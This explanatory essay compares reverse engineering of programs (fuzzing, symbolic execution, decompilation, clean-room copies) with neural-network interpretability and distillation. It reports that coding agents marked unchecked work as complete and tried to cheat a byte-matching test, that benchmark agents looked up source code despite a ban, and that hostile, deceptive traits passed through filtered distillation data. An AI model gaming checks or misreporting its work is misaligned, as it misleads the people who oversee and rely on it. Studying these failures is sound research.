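Matching only helps with code that someone has seen before. Analysts often run a program to find out what the rest of it does, so that the processor does the calculations they would otherwise follow by hand. Most interpretability research also depends on running the network. In both fields, a run shows what happens on one input, so a large part of the work is finding inputs that reveal something new.

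### Debuggers and sandboxes

A debugger lets an analyst pause a program at a chosen instruction, read or change any register or memory location, and then resume the program. In the price function, an analyst could pause at the `add` instruction and watch `edx` grow with each price. They could also change `esi`, which holds the number of values, and see how this affects the total.

A sandbox is an isolated system, usually a simulated computer, that records what a suspicious program does to files, settings and network connections. Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed 21 malware analysts, all of whom use simulated computers for this. Seven also run malware to get past its encryption, because it has to decrypt its own code before the processor can execute it. Fifteen let each sample run for less than five minutes, partly because they have so many to analyze.

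Some malware does nothing harmful while running in a sandbox. It may attack only computers set to a particular language or time zone, or look for files that the sandbox doesn't have. Some analysts therefore make the sandbox resemble the intended victim's computer, and most use a debugger or alter the malware to get past its checks. If they still see nothing harmful, they can't tell whether the program is harmless or the conditions were wrong, so they usually go back to reading the code.

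### Recording and changing activations

Neural networks are easier to observe than ordinary programs. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation without changing the calculation. Researchers can also repeat a run exactly if they fix the random choices and the order of the arithmetic. Ordinary programs are often harder to repeat because they may depend on the time, messages from other computers or the order in which tasks finish.

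The inputs that activate a feature most strongly help researchers to label it, but they don't show what the rest of the network does with the feature. For that, researchers use activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with activations from another. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The procedure has five steps:

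1. Run the model on the Italy prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the France prompt and note how strongly it prefers "Paris" to "Rome".
3. Run the France prompt again, but overwrite the activations at one place, such as one layer's output at the word "France", with those saved from the same place in the Italy run.
4. Let the later layers finish the calculation, and measure how far the answer has moved towards "Rome".
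5. Repeat the third and fourth steps for other places in the model.

One common measure uses D, the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris":

effect = (D_patched − D_France) / (D_Italy − D_France)

If D is −4 for the France prompt, 4 for the Italy prompt and 2 after patching, the effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Patching this one place moves the answer three quarters of the way from Paris to Rome, which suggests that the place carries much of the information about the country. The method can't find the parts that make the model answer with a city, because they do the same thing in both runs.

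Patching every activation separately takes a lot of computing power, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects. A gradient measures how much a very small change in an activation would affect the output. Patching usually makes a large change, so the estimate can be poor.

Steering also changes activations during a run, but the researcher adds a chosen direction instead of copying values from another prompt. Anthropic did this when it strengthened features in Claude 3 Sonnet. An analyst does much the same when they overwrite a variable in a debugger to see what the program does next. Steering can show that adding a direction causes a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce it.

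### How activations have misled researchers

The apparent meaning of a direction can depend on which texts researchers use. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and others on BERT, an early language model. People read the sentences that activated a given direction most strongly and described what those sentences had in common. When the sentences came from a different dataset, people gave the same direction a very different meaning.

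People can also find plausible meanings for arbitrary directions, so a convincing label is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. The features an SAE finds depend on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one.

Patching tests cause and effect, but it can also mislead. The review lists a 2023 study by Makelov and others among its examples of convincing interpretations that turned out to be false. A layer with two neurons shows how patching along a single direction can go wrong. Neuron 1 differs between the two countries, but no later layer uses it. Neuron 2 would make the model answer "Rome" if it were positive, but it is always zero in ordinary runs, where the answer comes from elsewhere in the model.

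| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| France | −1 | 0 |
| Italy | 1 | 0 |
| France, patched along the direction (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The patch adds 1 to both neurons in the France run, so that its reading along (1, 1) matches the Italy run's. Neuron 2 becomes positive and the answer changes to "Rome", so it looks as if the model stores the country along this direction. In ordinary runs, however, this direction has no influence on the answer. Replacing both neurons' values with those from the Italy run would have revealed the mistake, because neuron 2 would have stayed at zero and the answer would not have changed.

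Patching activations may create a combination that no real input produces, and the model may then behave in unusual ways. An analyst using a debugger takes the same risk when setting a variable to a value the program could never have computed.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing, which Liu and colleagues used on decompiled functions, is the automatic generation of test inputs. It began when one of three researchers, Miller, Fredriksen and So, was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm, and noise on the line added random characters that crashed ordinary programs. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), they fed random characters to 88 programs on purpose. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs they tried on each system crashed or stopped responding.

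Miller repeated the experiment with other colleagues about thirty years later. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Wilson, 2021) gives failure rates of 12% on Linux, 15% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD. Wilson calls this little improvement. That seems harsh, since the rates had fallen by roughly half, but the causes were still the same basic programming mistakes.

Random input rarely gets far into a program, because the first check on its format rejects it. Modern fuzzers therefore use coverage, a record of which parts of the program have run. The most common fuzzers count edges, which are steps from one basic block to another in the control-flow graph. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, changes one slightly and runs the program on it. If the run takes an edge that no earlier run took, the fuzzer keeps the new input and later changes it further. Otherwise it discards the input.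 This process lets the fuzzer get past a series of checks one at a time.

Google runs a free fuzzing service for open-source software. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, by May 2025 the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. Google reported that the service was already running 10 trillion test inputs a day when it covered only 47 projects.

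Fuzzers can still miss much of a program's code. SecurityWeek quotes an older estimate from Google that the service reached about 30% of a project's code on average. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, a media library in which a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. The service had fuzzed GStreamer for seven years but covered only around 19% of its code.

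Full coverage would not have guaranteed that the code was safe. A run with a single price takes all four edges of the price function, so a fuzzer would then have no new edges to find. But the function still fails on two prices of 2,000,000,000. Their sum doesn't fit in a signed 32-bit number, so the result is −294,967,296.

GitHub gives a similar example from a small web server. A fuzzer ran one function 1,910 times without a crash, but the function divides by zero if a field in the request is exactly 4,312. Fuzzers also typically stop each run after a few milliseconds and limit input size. One vulnerability in the library libxml2 needs an input of more than two gigabytes.

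### Asking a solver for the right input

Suppose a program crashes only if 3x + 7 equals 1,000, where x is a 32-bit input. Only x = 331 works, so each random try has a 1 in 2³² chance, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. At a thousand tries a second, a fuzzer would need about 50 days on average. Coverage doesn't help, because 330 takes the same edge as 5 and every other wrong value. Some fuzzers also track the values a program compares, which helps when the input appears in the comparison unchanged.

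Symbolic execution finds the value by treating x as an unknown. The tool follows the program and records what each step does to x. When it reaches the branch, it uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions, to check whether each outcome is possible. Both are, so the tool follows both paths, with the condition 3x + 7 = 1,000 on one and 3x + 7 ≠ 1,000 on the other. The conditions collected along a path are together called its path condition. Solving the first path's condition gives x = 331, and the analyst can run the real program on 331 to confirm the crash.

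*KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) showed that this could work on real software. The tool also treats each division as a branch on whether the divisor can be zero, and a check of this kind would expose the value 4,312 in the web server. In two minutes, KLEE produced 37 tests that together ran every executable line of `tr`, a small program that replaces characters in a text. Its tests for the Coreutils collection reached 84.5% of the lines, excluding library code, more than the developers' own tests did. Across 452 programs it found 56 serious bugs, including three that had been in Coreutils for more than 15 years.

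KLEE needs the source code, which it compiles to an intermediate language, but other tools apply the same idea to binaries. All of them face path explosion. As *Countering the Path Explosion Problem in the Symbolic Execution of Hardware Designs* (2023) explains, the number of paths to explore doubles at each branch. Thirty independent branches give 2³⁰ paths, or about a billion.

Loops and function calls are the main reasons the number of paths grows so large, according to *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016). If the number of prices is unknown, the price function has a separate path for each possible number of passes through its loop, which makes more than two billion paths through four basic blocks. When Cadar and colleagues tested KLEE on Coreutils with one gigabyte of memory, the peak number of paths it followed at once averaged 51,385 across the programs.

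The conditions can also be too hard to solve. The survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still calls constraint solving the main bottleneck. A solver would have been of little use against Gauss, whose key comes from a calculation designed to be impossible to reverse.

Many tools therefore combine symbolic execution with ordinary runs. A tool can run the program on a real input, collect the conditions along that path, change one of them and solve for a new input. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) describes Driller, which leaves most of the exploration to a fuzzer and uses symbolic execution only when the fuzzer gets stuck.

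### AI agents and the bugs that fuzzers miss

FFmpeg, a widely used video library, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a vulnerability that had been in FFmpeg for 16 years. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and records which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Normal frames have only a few slices, but in a frame with 65,536 of them, one slice gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats that slice as an empty position and writes outside its own memory.

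Every fuzzer had missed this because adding more slices to a frame runs the same code as before, so a fuzzer gets no signal to keep adding them until it reaches 65,536. Claude Mythos Preview found the problem in the source code. In such searches, the model reads the code, guesses where a vulnerability might be and runs the program to test the guess, much as the reverse engineers in the study by Votipka and colleagues did.

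*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a similar experience with radare2, an open-source reverse engineering tool. After years of fuzzing and static analysis, the tool's maintainer received 372 vulnerability reports from an AI scanner and found no false positives among them.

Agents have not made fuzzers unnecessary, though. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two Google systems that check new code in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. From April to September 2026, the AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Fuzzilli filed more vulnerability reports, 178 to BigSleep's 95, but most of Fuzzilli's were duplicates or led to no fix.

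Only 25% of the vulnerabilities overlapped. That method tends to underestimate the overlap, which was about 60% in separate experiments, but even 60% leaves many vulnerabilities that only one of the two systems could find. Groß could not make a useful comparison of their costs. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes seven vulnerabilities in a test collection that were found only when agents and a fuzzer worked together. An agent can build a valid ZIP file with a suspicious entry, and a fuzzer can try millions of variations a second.

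A computer can easily recognise a crash. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) looks at logic bugs, in which the program does the wrong thing without any sign that a fuzzer could detect. Almost all unwanted behaviour in a neural network is of this kind. A network turns any valid input into an output, and a harmful answer is as normal a result of the calculation as a helpful one. Researchers who search for bad behaviour therefore need a way to recognise it, such as a second model that scores the answers.

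### Searching a network's inputs

Once researchers have such a score, they can compute its gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the input slightly would increase the score. The program with x = 331 provided no such guidance. In feature synthesis, a computer starts with a picture, changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises a chosen neuron's activation, and repeats this many times. An added penalty discourages unnatural pictures. Researchers can use the same method to search for an input that produces a particular output. This is harder with text, because a small step away from one word doesn't usually lead to another word.

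Sharkey and colleagues cite studies in which real examples explained neurons better than synthetic pictures did, and others in which these methods struggled to find backdoors. Gradients can also disappear altogether. Consider a neuron with 32 inputs, each either 0 or 1, where f again replaces negative results with zero:

a = f(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₂ − 31)

Suppose a neuron is active only if all 32 of its binary inputs are 1, which happens for one combination in 2³². If several inputs are 0, both the activation and the gradient are zero, so a search that follows the gradient can't tell which inputs to change. Recording the neuron's activations shows only zeros until someone tries the right combination. Reading its weights would reveal the condition at once, but in a real network the condition could be spread over many neurons.

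Another approach is to calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs, as static analysers do for programs. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

h₁ = f(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = f(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y can't be larger than 2. This proves the limit for every possible input, including untested ones. But the real maximum is 1, because the two neurons can never be active together.

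Finding the exact maximum means treating the cases x₁ > x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ separately, as symbolic execution follows both sides of a branch. Thirty neurons can have up to 2³⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, so this method also suffers from path explosion. Simple limits avoid this problem but tend to become looser with every layer. Someone also has to express the unwanted behaviour as a condition on numbers, which is easy for "y is above 1.5" and very hard for "the answer is deceptive".

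Networks also lack a good equivalent of coverage. In most networks every weight takes part in every run, so if researchers counted weights as a fuzzer counts edges, the first input would give them full coverage. Counting the neurons that have been active at least once isn't much better. In the pentagon example, a picture of a car activates neuron 1, which would then count as tested even if nobody had tried a dog or snow. Features would be a better unit, but different SAEs produce different lists of them. GStreamer's developers could see that 81% of their code had never run, but someone who has tested a language model on a billion sentences has no comparable figure for how much remains untested.

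## Rebuilding a program and checking the copy against the original

A person who thinks they understand a program can build a copy and compare it with the original. Some projects require the copy to compile to the same bytes. Others only require it to behave the same way in a set of tests, which is easier to achieve but proves less. AI agents suit this work because they can try one version after another for hours, as long as a computer can check which versions are right.

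People copy neural networks too, usually by training a new network to imitate an existing one's outputs. The copy can be very good even if nobody understands how either network works.

### Writing source code until the bytes match

In a matching decompilation, every function has to compile to the same machine code as in the original binary, down to the choice of registers and the order of the instructions. Volunteers have done this for a number of old console games. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, and Lewis, in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, describe the work as a loop that a person or an agent can follow:

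1. Choose a function and read its disassembly.
2. Write C code that seems to do the same thing.
3. Compile it with the compiler and settings that the game's developers used.
4. Compare the resulting instructions with the original ones.
5. Change the C code where they differ and compile it again.
6. When nothing differs, add the function to the project, check that the whole game still builds, and save the result.

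Suppose someone trying to match the price function declares the counter `i` as unsigned. The compiler then produces `jae`, the jump for unsigned comparisons, where the original has `jge`, the signed version. The mismatch shows that `i` should be signed, and changing its type fixes the jump. Declaring `total` as unsigned would cause no mismatch, so a match doesn't always show which type the programmer wrote.

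Small choices in the C code can also change which registers the compiler uses throughout a function. This gave Lewis particular trouble in Snowboard Kids, whose developers used IDO, a compiler by the computer maker SGI. IDO ran on hardware that is now obsolete, and its source code was not available. Volunteers had to reverse engineer parts of the compiler and convert it to run on modern computers before they could match games reliably.

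Ordinary decompiler output almost never passes this check. Lewis used a script to run m2c, a decompiler for such projects, on every unmatched function in Snowboard Kids. Only 17 of the 1,830 functions (0.93%) matched. Most of the others needed a person or an agent to work out how the original programmer might have written the code.

### When the score improves and the code gets worse

Comparing bytes shows clearly whether the finished copy matches the original, but the percentage of matching instructions can mislead people before then. *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* (Lewis, 2026) describes using a permuter, a program that makes small random changes to C code and keeps those that raise the percentage. Claude was meant to do the reasoning, and the permuter was meant to find the last few details. Lewis let the permuter run only on functions that already matched by more than 95%.

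The permuter added pointless loops and reused variables for unrelated purposes. It might even delete a function call that was in the original because the remaining instructions then lined up better. Claude treated these oddities as clues and built on them, so Lewis stopped using the permuter on that project.

C code that compiles to exactly the original bytes can still be hard to read. Lewis wants the code to look like something a programmer of the time would plausibly have written, with simple loops and sensible data structures. This also helps with later functions, which often use the same structures. Comparing bytes can't check for this, so a person has to judge the code's quality.

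### How long whole games took

| Game | Size | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenEye 007 | 208 files | November 2016 to August 2026 |
| Snowboard Kids 2 | 2,995 functions | 596 days |
| Snowboard Kids | 2,145 functions | 84 days |
| Pilotwings 64 | About 1,800 functions | 74 days |

Lewis warns against crediting AI with the drop from 596 days to 84. Nearly two years of work on the sequel had already made Snowboard Kids much easier to decompile. Snowboard Kids also has fewer functions, so although it took about a seventh of the time, the rate was only about five times as high (25.5 functions per day against 5.0). On the other hand, IDO made the functions harder to match than the GCC compiler used for the sequel.

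The 596 days include work by AI agents, so they don't measure how long people would take without AI either. Agents quite quickly raised the share of matched code in Snowboard Kids 2 from about 25% to 58%. Progress then slowed, and Lewis got further by giving agents functions that resembled ones already matched. In February 2026 Lewis described the project as stuck at around 75%, "this time perhaps for good", but it was complete by August. Snowboard Kids had the advantage of strong models and good tools for agents from the first day. Its agents also kept a shared file of notes on how IDO compiles code, so a discovery about one function could help with others.

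Human experts still did some of the hardest work. They intervened in about 4.8% of the commits (saved changes) that produced matches, and Lewis does not think the project could have succeeded without them.

Lewis presents Pilotwings 64 as an example of what a motivated human team with the right expertise can do. The team completed roughly 24 functions a day, almost the same pace as the Snowboard Kids project. This comparison is also imperfect, because Pilotwings 64 has fewer functions but more compiled code, but it suggests that expertise can matter as much as AI.

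The GoldenEye figure is the least informative about difficulty, because elapsed years are a poor guide to how many hours volunteers worked. Ernicke reports in *Mission erfüllt* that the finished project can rebuild the American, Japanese and European versions of the game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes many of the decompilations completed in 2026 to years of earlier human work. It says AI mostly completed the final part, where such projects used to stall.

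### What identical bytes prove

If two binaries contain the same bytes, a processor will run them identically under the same conditions. They will behave the same way on every input, including untested ones, and have the same bugs. The person checking doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the source code, so the method suits agents that sometimes make things up.

The proof covers the whole program only when everything matches. A matched function may call an incorrectly rebuilt one or read a table containing wrong values. Until the rest is finished, the match shows only that this function would behave correctly if the code and data it depends on were correct.

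Identical bytes also don't reveal what the code is for. As Ernicke points out, the volunteers still don't have the names and comments that GoldenEye's developer, Rare, gave its code. Someone could call the function that adds prices `count_enemies`, and it would compile to the same instructions. Readers have to check a function's name against how the program uses it, much as interpretability researchers must check a feature's label.

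A complete match still greatly helps anyone who wants to understand a program. Lewis expects players who compete for the fastest time in Snowboard Kids to use the source code to learn what determines a racer's speed. They would otherwise have to infer this from watching the game.

### Heumann's first-person shooter

One project shows what can happen when agents decompile a program without such a check. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026), Heumann describes three months of work on an old game, identified only as a popular first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies it as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009. Heumann wanted readable C++ code that would compile and behave like the original, and at first also planned to fix security problems and make the game run on other systems.

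During the first month, three agents decompiled code in IDA Pro and a fourth reviewed it. Each source file had its own entry in a public-style task list, and the agents discussed their work in a Discord chat that people could join. The agents got an automatic message whenever the code failed to build.

Heumann spent much of the month keeping the agents on task. Some moved to a new function before finishing the last one, or marked work as complete without checking it properly. The agents got an hourly reminder to reread a document that listed the goal and the rules. Heumann also had them condense their notes when their context windows were 42% full, instead of the usual 90%, since an agent rarely needs the details of a function it has finished.

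By the end of the month, the agents had decompiled about 80% of the game. It started, displayed its main menu and loaded maps. Heumann and the other participants took this as a sign that the code was good.

The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had given functions the wrong parameters and misjudged the layout of data structures. They had invented some logic and left out some of the original logic as unnecessary. In one case the original game read its settings directly from memory, while the new version looked each one up in a table, which was far slower.

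The reviewer had caught some bugs but missed these deeper problems. Heumann blames the lack of a definition of correctness. Because the plan allowed improvements, the reviewer couldn't tell whether a difference from the original was a mistake or intentional. It also tended to accept any reason an agent gave for a change in the code comments, instead of checking the binary.

Heumann postponed the improvements and introduced an oracle, an automatic test that showed the agents whether a rebuilt function matched the original. According to Tom's Hardware, it compared the functions byte for byte, and the agents first tried to cheat it. Cheating can be possible if such a test checks only the compiled result. For example, pasting the original machine instructions into a C++ file would produce the right bytes without recovering any source code. The rules therefore also have to limit what counts as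 source code.

By October 2026 the rebuilt code contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% of the functions matched the original byte for byte. Heumann had reported that the game was fully playable. TechSpot describes 17 agents, so the project had grown considerably since its first month. The agents used an estimated 600 to 700 billion tokens. Heumann estimated the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions and $200,000 or more without them.

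The functions that don't match may still behave correctly, because a compiler can produce different instructions for the same calculation. But the evidence that they do is weaker, and the first month showed that a game running is little proof that its code is correct. A player could finish every level without triggering an error in a function that handles a rare network failure.

Heumann's account shows that the agents could produce a lot of convincing code while getting its meaning wrong, and that having a second agent read the code was a poor substitute for comparing it with the binary. The account does not isolate the effect of the oracle, because the number of agents and the goals also changed.

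### Copying behaviour without copying code

A company that wants to sell a compatible product could infringe copyright if it copies the original code or writes something very close to it. Clean-room reimplementation reduces this risk by dividing the work between two teams. One studies the original and writes a specification, which describes what the program must do but not how its code does it. The other team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification. Lawyers often check the documents that pass between the teams.

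The best-known case is the BIOS of the IBM PC, the built-in program that started the computer and gave other software access to the keyboard, screen and disks. When IBM introduced the PC in 1981, most of its parts came from other companies, so the BIOS was one of the main obstacles to building a compatible computer. IBM had printed the BIOS source code in a manual that anyone could read, but the code remained under copyright.

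By 1983, Columbia Data Products and Compaq were selling compatible computers with their own BIOS. Phoenix Technologies then used the two-team method to make a BIOS that it licensed to other manufacturers from 1984, which allowed many more companies to build compatible machines. IBM took action against manufacturers it accused of copying its code, including Eagle Computer and Corona Data Systems, which both agreed to replace their BIOS.

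A new BIOS had to produce the same results as IBM's, but its bytes were supposed to be different. Reviewers and buyers judged compatibility by running popular software, particularly Microsoft Flight Simulator and the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3. These were demanding tests because both programs used the hardware in unusual ways, but a difference that affected only some other program could still go unnoticed.

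Samba and Wine also reproduce behaviour without copying code, though neither relies on a strict division into two teams. Samba lets computers running Linux and similar systems share files with Windows. Andrew Tridgell began it in Australia around the end of 1991 by recording the messages computers exchanged over a network and working out what the messages meant. Its developers later wrote tools that send the same random requests to a Windows server and to Samba and report any difference in the replies. Liu and colleagues used similar fuzzing to compare decompiled functions with their originals.

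Wine, which began in 1993, runs Windows programs on other operating systems. Its rules forbid contributors from disassembling Microsoft's code, so they rely on documentation and experiments. They write small tests of what a Windows function does, run them on real Windows to confirm the results, and then change Wine until its results match. The work continues more than thirty years later, partly because Windows keeps changing and partly because programs depend on undocumented behaviour.

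US courts have generally allowed reverse engineering for compatibility, within limits:

| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| NEC v. Intel (1989) | NEC's processor code did not infringe Intel's copyright. A separate clean-room version had similar passages, which suggested that the task itself dictated them. |
| Sega v. Accolade (1992) | Disassembling a program can be fair use, meaning lawful copying without permission, if there is a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. |
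| Atari Games v. Nintendo (1992) | Reverse engineering can be fair use, but Atari could not rely on this after obtaining Nintendo's source code from the Copyright Office under false pretences. |
| Sony v. Connectix (2000) | Connectix could copy the PlayStation's BIOS while developing a competing product that contained none of Sony's code. |
| Bowers v. Baystate (2003) | A licence that prohibits reverse engineering can be enforceable, even where copyright law would allow it. |
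| Google v. Oracle (2021) | Google's reuse of about 11,500 lines that declare Java functions was fair use. |

None of these decisions requires a clean room. The method is mainly useful as evidence that the people who wrote the new program had nothing to copy from. On contract terms, the decision in Bowers is less favourable to reverse engineers than the EU directive.

### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of reimplementation into a test for AI agents. An agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and must write new source code, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. File permissions let the agent run the program but not open it in a tool such as Ghidra, and the agent has no internet access. It has to work out what the program does by choosing inputs and looking at the results.

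The 200 tasks come from open-source projects. Half of them have more than 8,635 lines of source code, and the largest has 2.7 million. They include small command-line tools as well as FFmpeg, the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter. Each run may last up to six hours.

Another agent wrote the tests with full access to the source code. It tried different inputs on the original program, recorded the results and kept adding tests to reach lines of code that had not yet run. The researchers discarded any test that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. The agents being tested never saw these tests.

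In the first results, published in May 2026, none of the nine models passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Within days, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a task. It did so at two reasoning-effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. Both models predate GPT-6 Astra, so newer agents may do much better.

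Some of the failures seem to come from stopping too early. Agents submitted their work in 98.1% of runs, and hardly any used all the time or steps allowed. GPT-5.4 typically issued only 17 commands per task and wrote almost all of its code in a single step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically issued 868 commands and did better, but it was far more expensive.

The copies were often quite unlike the originals. Those that passed at least three quarters of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Some of that difference may be due to features the copies lacked. It also fits a preference for a few files with fewer, longer functions. A successful copy therefore doesn't show how the original programmers organised their code.

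An agent may also already know the source code from its training, which a clean-room team couldn't allow. The task instructions quoted in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) require agents to work only from observed behaviour, even if they recognise the program, but this can't remove what a model learned in training. Yang and colleagues made models use a different programming language from the original. Two Claude models did noticeably worse, while three GPT models improved by 4.2 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't settle how much memory helped.

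Internet access made the problem worse. When the researchers allowed access but prohibited cheating, a panel of nine AI judges flagged three of the four models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up source code. The judges disagreed on about half the tasks for these models, so Yang and colleagues recommend blocking internet access altogether. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers a revised set of 50 tasks with more controls against duplicate tests and cheating.

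### What passing the tests leaves open

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a copy can pass every test and still differ from the original on other inputs. The size of the gap depends on how the tests were chosen. Suppose that they are a random sample of the inputs people actually use, and that the copy is wrong on a fraction p of those inputs. The chance that it passes n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A copy that is wrong on 0.39% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing all 770 tests. Passing them all is therefore good evidence that the copy is wrong on fewer than about 4 inputs in 1,000. But it is almost no evidence about how the copy handles a condition that occurs once in four billion inputs, such as x = 331 in the earlier example.

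The agent that wrote ProgramBench's tests looked for code that had not yet run, so the tests are better at finding missing features than a random sample would be. Across 100 of the projects, they ran 79.7% of the source lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. But they ran only 46.7% of FFmpeg's lines, so a copy of FFmpeg could leave out whatever the remaining code does and still pass.

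Using a rebuilt program also tests it, but usually less systematically. Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and a backdoor used by Turla, a Russian espionage group. Intezer worked from the shipped binaries and vendors' documentation. Adding a feature to Slack shows that the rebuilt code was good enough to extend, but not that the rest of the program behaves like the original. With a backdoor, an investigator may most need to get the rarely used parts right.

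### Training one network to imitate another

The usual way to copy a neural network's behaviour is distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to replace large networks with smaller ones that need less computation to run.

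A network that classifies pictures first calculates a score zᵢ for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

The temperature, T, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a picture of a handwritten 2 gets a score of 8 for "2", 4 for "3" and 2 for "7", and these are the only options.

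| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.8% | 23.1% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.2% | 14.0% |

An ordinary training label records only that the picture is a 2. The teacher's probabilities also show that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7. The student trains on the probabilities at the higher temperature, where such differences have more influence.

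Hinton and colleagues tested this on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way but only 74 when it also learned from the probabilities the large network assigned to each digit. They then removed every picture of a 3 from the small network's training data. After they adjusted one constant in the small network, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for pictures of other digits had contained enough information about 3s for the small network to recognise them.

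Like the agents in ProgramBench, a student learns from the original's outputs without access to its internal workings. It can also differ from the original on inputs it hasn't encountered. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) found that students' outputs often differed from their teachers' even when the students were large enough to match them exactly, partly because training failed to find weights that would do so.

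Distillation skips the step of clean-room work that requires understanding the original. Before anyone at Phoenix could write a new BIOS, someone had to describe the old one in words that another engineer could follow. Distillation trains the student on the teacher's outputs without any such description, and the result is another set of weights that nobody can read. A smaller student may be easier to study, but an explanation of it would not automatically apply to the teacher.

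Someone could reproduce a neural network byte for byte without understanding how it works. With the same training data, code, random choices and hardware, they could in principle train it again and get exactly the same weights. An exact match would prove that they had the right recipe for making the network, but the recipe doesn't explain how the weights produce an answer.

### Traits that the training data does not show

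Distillation can also copy more than anyone intended. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that wasn't purely numbers in the required format. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

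This training raised the share of the time that the student named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect. Experiments with other animals and trees gave similar results.

The same thing happened with more worrying traits. The researchers used a teacher whose answers had become hostile and deceptive after fine-tuning on insecure code. They filtered its number lists and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to almost 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

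The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student were different models, and a model asked to look for the trait in the numbers did not find it. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a message about owls that any reader could decode. The researchers attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights.

A simplified version of their argument uses a single output. Let w be the shared starting weights and w + d the teacher's weights after a small change that gives it the trait. For some input, let g be the gradient, which shows how much the output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d, where the dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. One small training step to reduce the difference changes the student's weights by

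s = η(g·d)g

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply s by d:

s·d = η(g·d)²

A square can't be negative, so whatever the input is about, the step moves the student's weights partly in the direction of the teacher's change, or at right angles to it, but never in the opposite direction. If the student starts from different weights, its gradient is different too, and the argument no longer applies. The proof covers only one small step, so it doesn't guarantee that a trait will carry over in a full training run, though the experiments show that it can.

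This makes a distilled model harder to inspect than the product of a clean room. A lawyer can read a specification and remove passages that resemble the original code, because everything that passes between the teams is written for people. Cloud, Le and colleagues removed everything suspicious they could find from the number lists, and the student still came to prefer owls. Comparing teacher and student only on number lists would not have revealed this preference, which became apparent only when someone asked about animals.

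## Turning a trained network into a readable program

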